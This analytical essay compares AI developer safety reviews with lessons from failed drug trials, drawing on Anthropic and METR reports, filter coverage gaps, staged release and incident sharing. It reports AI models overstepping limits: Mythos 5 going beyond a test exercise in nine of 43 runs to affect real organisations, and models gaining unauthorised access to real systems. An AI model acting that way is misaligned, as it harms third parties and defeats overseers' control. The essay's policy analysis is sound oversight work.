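Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. METR then examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic believed its models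 had not reached that threshold. METR's two reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not explain why it disagreed with Anthropic on this point.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. This is a serious objection to confidential review of AI, because even a trusted reviewer would have no settled methods to apply.

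Anthropic also gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model assessing its own developer is hardly independent, but it could compare the draft with the internal record, which few outsiders can do.

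A human reviewer with that access could write down a rating and the reasons for it before reading the developer's. METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions would suit biological reviews too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can order an outside review of these reports but had not done so for the August one.

### Approval that outlives its evidence

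The French agency approved the later doses of BIA 10-2474 before anyone had taken the drug, and did not see the volunteers' results before the accident. A developer's approval of an AI model can similarly stay in force after someone connects the model to laboratory software, trains it further or discovers that a safeguard was not working.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the biological and chemical risk from its models as "very low but not negligible". For its most capable models, the rating relied heavily on filters that block dangerous answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's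 February assessment did not include these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic later searched the exchanges with another model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

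This is reassuring, but if the 30 came from the 378 flagged exercises, finding nothing clearly concerning among them is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with about 34 concerning exercises among the 378. Anthropic also admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a role in these exercises would have been enough. An attacker's questions would have been hardest to recognise there, so it would have been worth reading all 378.

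In August Anthropic changed its rating for February from very low to low. That was the right response, but it came six months after the original rating, and only because someone had found the gap. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it does not know about.

Some re-testing rules already exist. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to its February report, Anthropic also generally runs a special round of hacking before introducing a significantly changed filter. It released new models and changed its filters repeatedly while the contractor gap was open, so it had occasions to re-test. But testing a model or a filter would not by itself show that a setting had switched the filter off on the contractors'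 platforms.

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader rule. An audit would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of those assumptions failed. New releases and serious incidents would prompt another review, while automated checks would monitor for smaller changes. If the February rating had listed the assumption that filters covered everyone outside the company except named exemptions, an automated check could have tested it every day.

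AI systems change much more often than drugs, so fully reviewing every change would be impractical. A developer could repeat a short set of automated tests after small changes and save the expensive human trials for new tools, large gains in ability and failed safeguards.

### Release to everyone at once

Six men received TGN1412 within about an hour, before the first had time to fall ill. Similarly, a developer that releases an AI model worldwide gives everyone access before it can learn from the first users.

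Anthropic avoided this with Claude Mythos by first giving it to selected companies and government agencies. SecureBio says the decision gave defenders time to find and repair vulnerable computer systems, but that it worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. The public release of Fable followed two months later.

Staged release would offer less protection against biological misuse because, as with TGN1412, waiting helps only if harm appears before the next stage begins. Anthropic expects that a biological weapons project would take months and might give little early warning, so a two-month delay could pass without visible harm even if someone was misusing the model. The first users are also the most trusted, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how the public would behave. The delay would still help a developer find unexpected abilities and test its filters, but defenders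 usually need much longer to develop a vaccine than to repair software.

Stopping rules matter during testing as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Suppose testers had done the runs one at a time, in random order, and checked each before starting the next. On average, they would have met the first such action after

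(43 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 4.4 runs

and could have prevented the other eight.

The ability to stop quickly helps only once someone notices the problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the models had been exposed for several weeks, including about two weeks in which the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. In Rennes, Biotrial could likewise have stopped dosing at once, but it gave the sixth dose because nobody had asked how the first patient was.

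A developer can withdraw a closed model from everyone but cannot withdraw an open-weight one, just as a doctor cannot remove a drug that a patient has already absorbed. Before releasing either kind of model, the developer should decide which findings would delay or restrict access and who would make that decision. For a closed model, one confirmed method of getting past the biological filters on most questions could be enough. A written rule helps little if its threshold is too high, as in the BIA 10-2474 protocol, which set the threshold at severe reactions in four people.

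### Warnings that stay with one company

Before the TGN1412 trial, the MHRA could not easily link its records of trial designs to its records of serious reactions, so it would have had difficulty noticing a pattern across companies. AI developers can also have related failures without knowing about each other's.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Mowshowitz writes that the company noticed them only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. That search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant files, which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR. Those files contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent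 cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Other developers that used the same partner could have had the same problem. A reviewer with only one company's files might mistake it for an isolated accident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a common set of practices.

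An attacker could split a biology project across several companies' models so that no single developer saw enough to be alarmed. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Some users had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Public reports like this help other developers learn what to look for, but they probably leave out the details those developers would need to recognise the same person on their own models.

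The law covers only part of this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines these incidents mainly by injuries and greatly increased catastrophic risk, so the contractor gap, which involved no clear misuse, would probably not count. After the hacking incidents, the office of US Representative Casar pressed Anthropic in a letter about what it had disclosed to any government body and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

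METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot concerned misalignment, but a biological version could compare how each company's filters fail. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might accidentally pass on trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to resist such an assessment.

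A contract could let evaluators share limited facts about any safeguard failure, such as what failed, how long the failure lasted, how someone found it and what other companies should check. They could do this without revealing model designs or dangerous biology. These warnings might be more useful than those between drug companies because AI developers often use similar safeguards and the same outside testers, while drug companies' products can be chemically very different.

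### Safeguards before proof of danger

After the TGN1412 trial, European regulators recommended that the first dose of a high-risk drug take account of the smallest amount likely to have any effect. An AI developer can be similarly cautious by adding safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, instead of waiting until it has shown that the model has one.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It added filters that check questions and answers in real time, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

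The decision drew on a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic later summarised the results, and readers can use that summary to work out the score needed to reach the company's threshold.

| | Score | Compared with the internet alone |
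|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | 70% | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, and all the participants made critical mistakes. A developer that wanted proof of danger could have released it with ordinary safeguards. But the margin of error put its score anywhere from 50% to 76%, a range that includes the threshold. The range for Sonnet 4 was 31% to 53%, and Anthropic left that model under ordinary safeguards. (These ranges ignore any uncertainty in the internet group's score.)

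OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, it treated the model as highly capable in biology and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The main argument against such a default is that it hinders legitimate research. A low first dose adds a few days or weeks to a drug trial, but an AI filter can obstruct legitimate biologists for as long as they use the model. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's biological safeguards as very costly commercially. He defended them by citing concerning results from uplift trials and potential attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. Amodei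 was answering a critic and had an interest in stressing the company's sacrifices, but the burden on researchers is real.

The potential benefit is also large. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If safeguards lowered the annual chance of a comparable disaster by 1 in 10,000, they would save an average of about $1.4 billion a year, before counting any deaths:

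$13.8 trillion × 0.0001 = $1.38 billion

If the reduction were 1 in 10 million, the saving would be only $1.4 million, and nobody has measured the true reduction. The developer and its customers bear most of the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so a company considering only its own finances would probably do too little.

By February 2026 Anthropic required the stronger safeguards for any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, without repeating the trial. It reserved the trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but it leaves less evidence about how dangerous the most capable models are. For the newer Opus 4.6, the February report could give only Opus 4's trial result.

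Anthropic also exempts users with a legitimate need from its filters. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and a separate service for people with US security clearances did not require the filters. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained that model's filter to block far fewer harmless biology requests and checked that it still generally caught harmful ones. OpenAI still had biological filters when it released GPT-5.5.

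These adjustments resemble raising a drug's dose as evidence accumulates, and they are reasonable if the developer retests the safeguards each time. But once a developer assumes that a model may be dangerous, a reviewer has to check where the filters run as well as how well they work.
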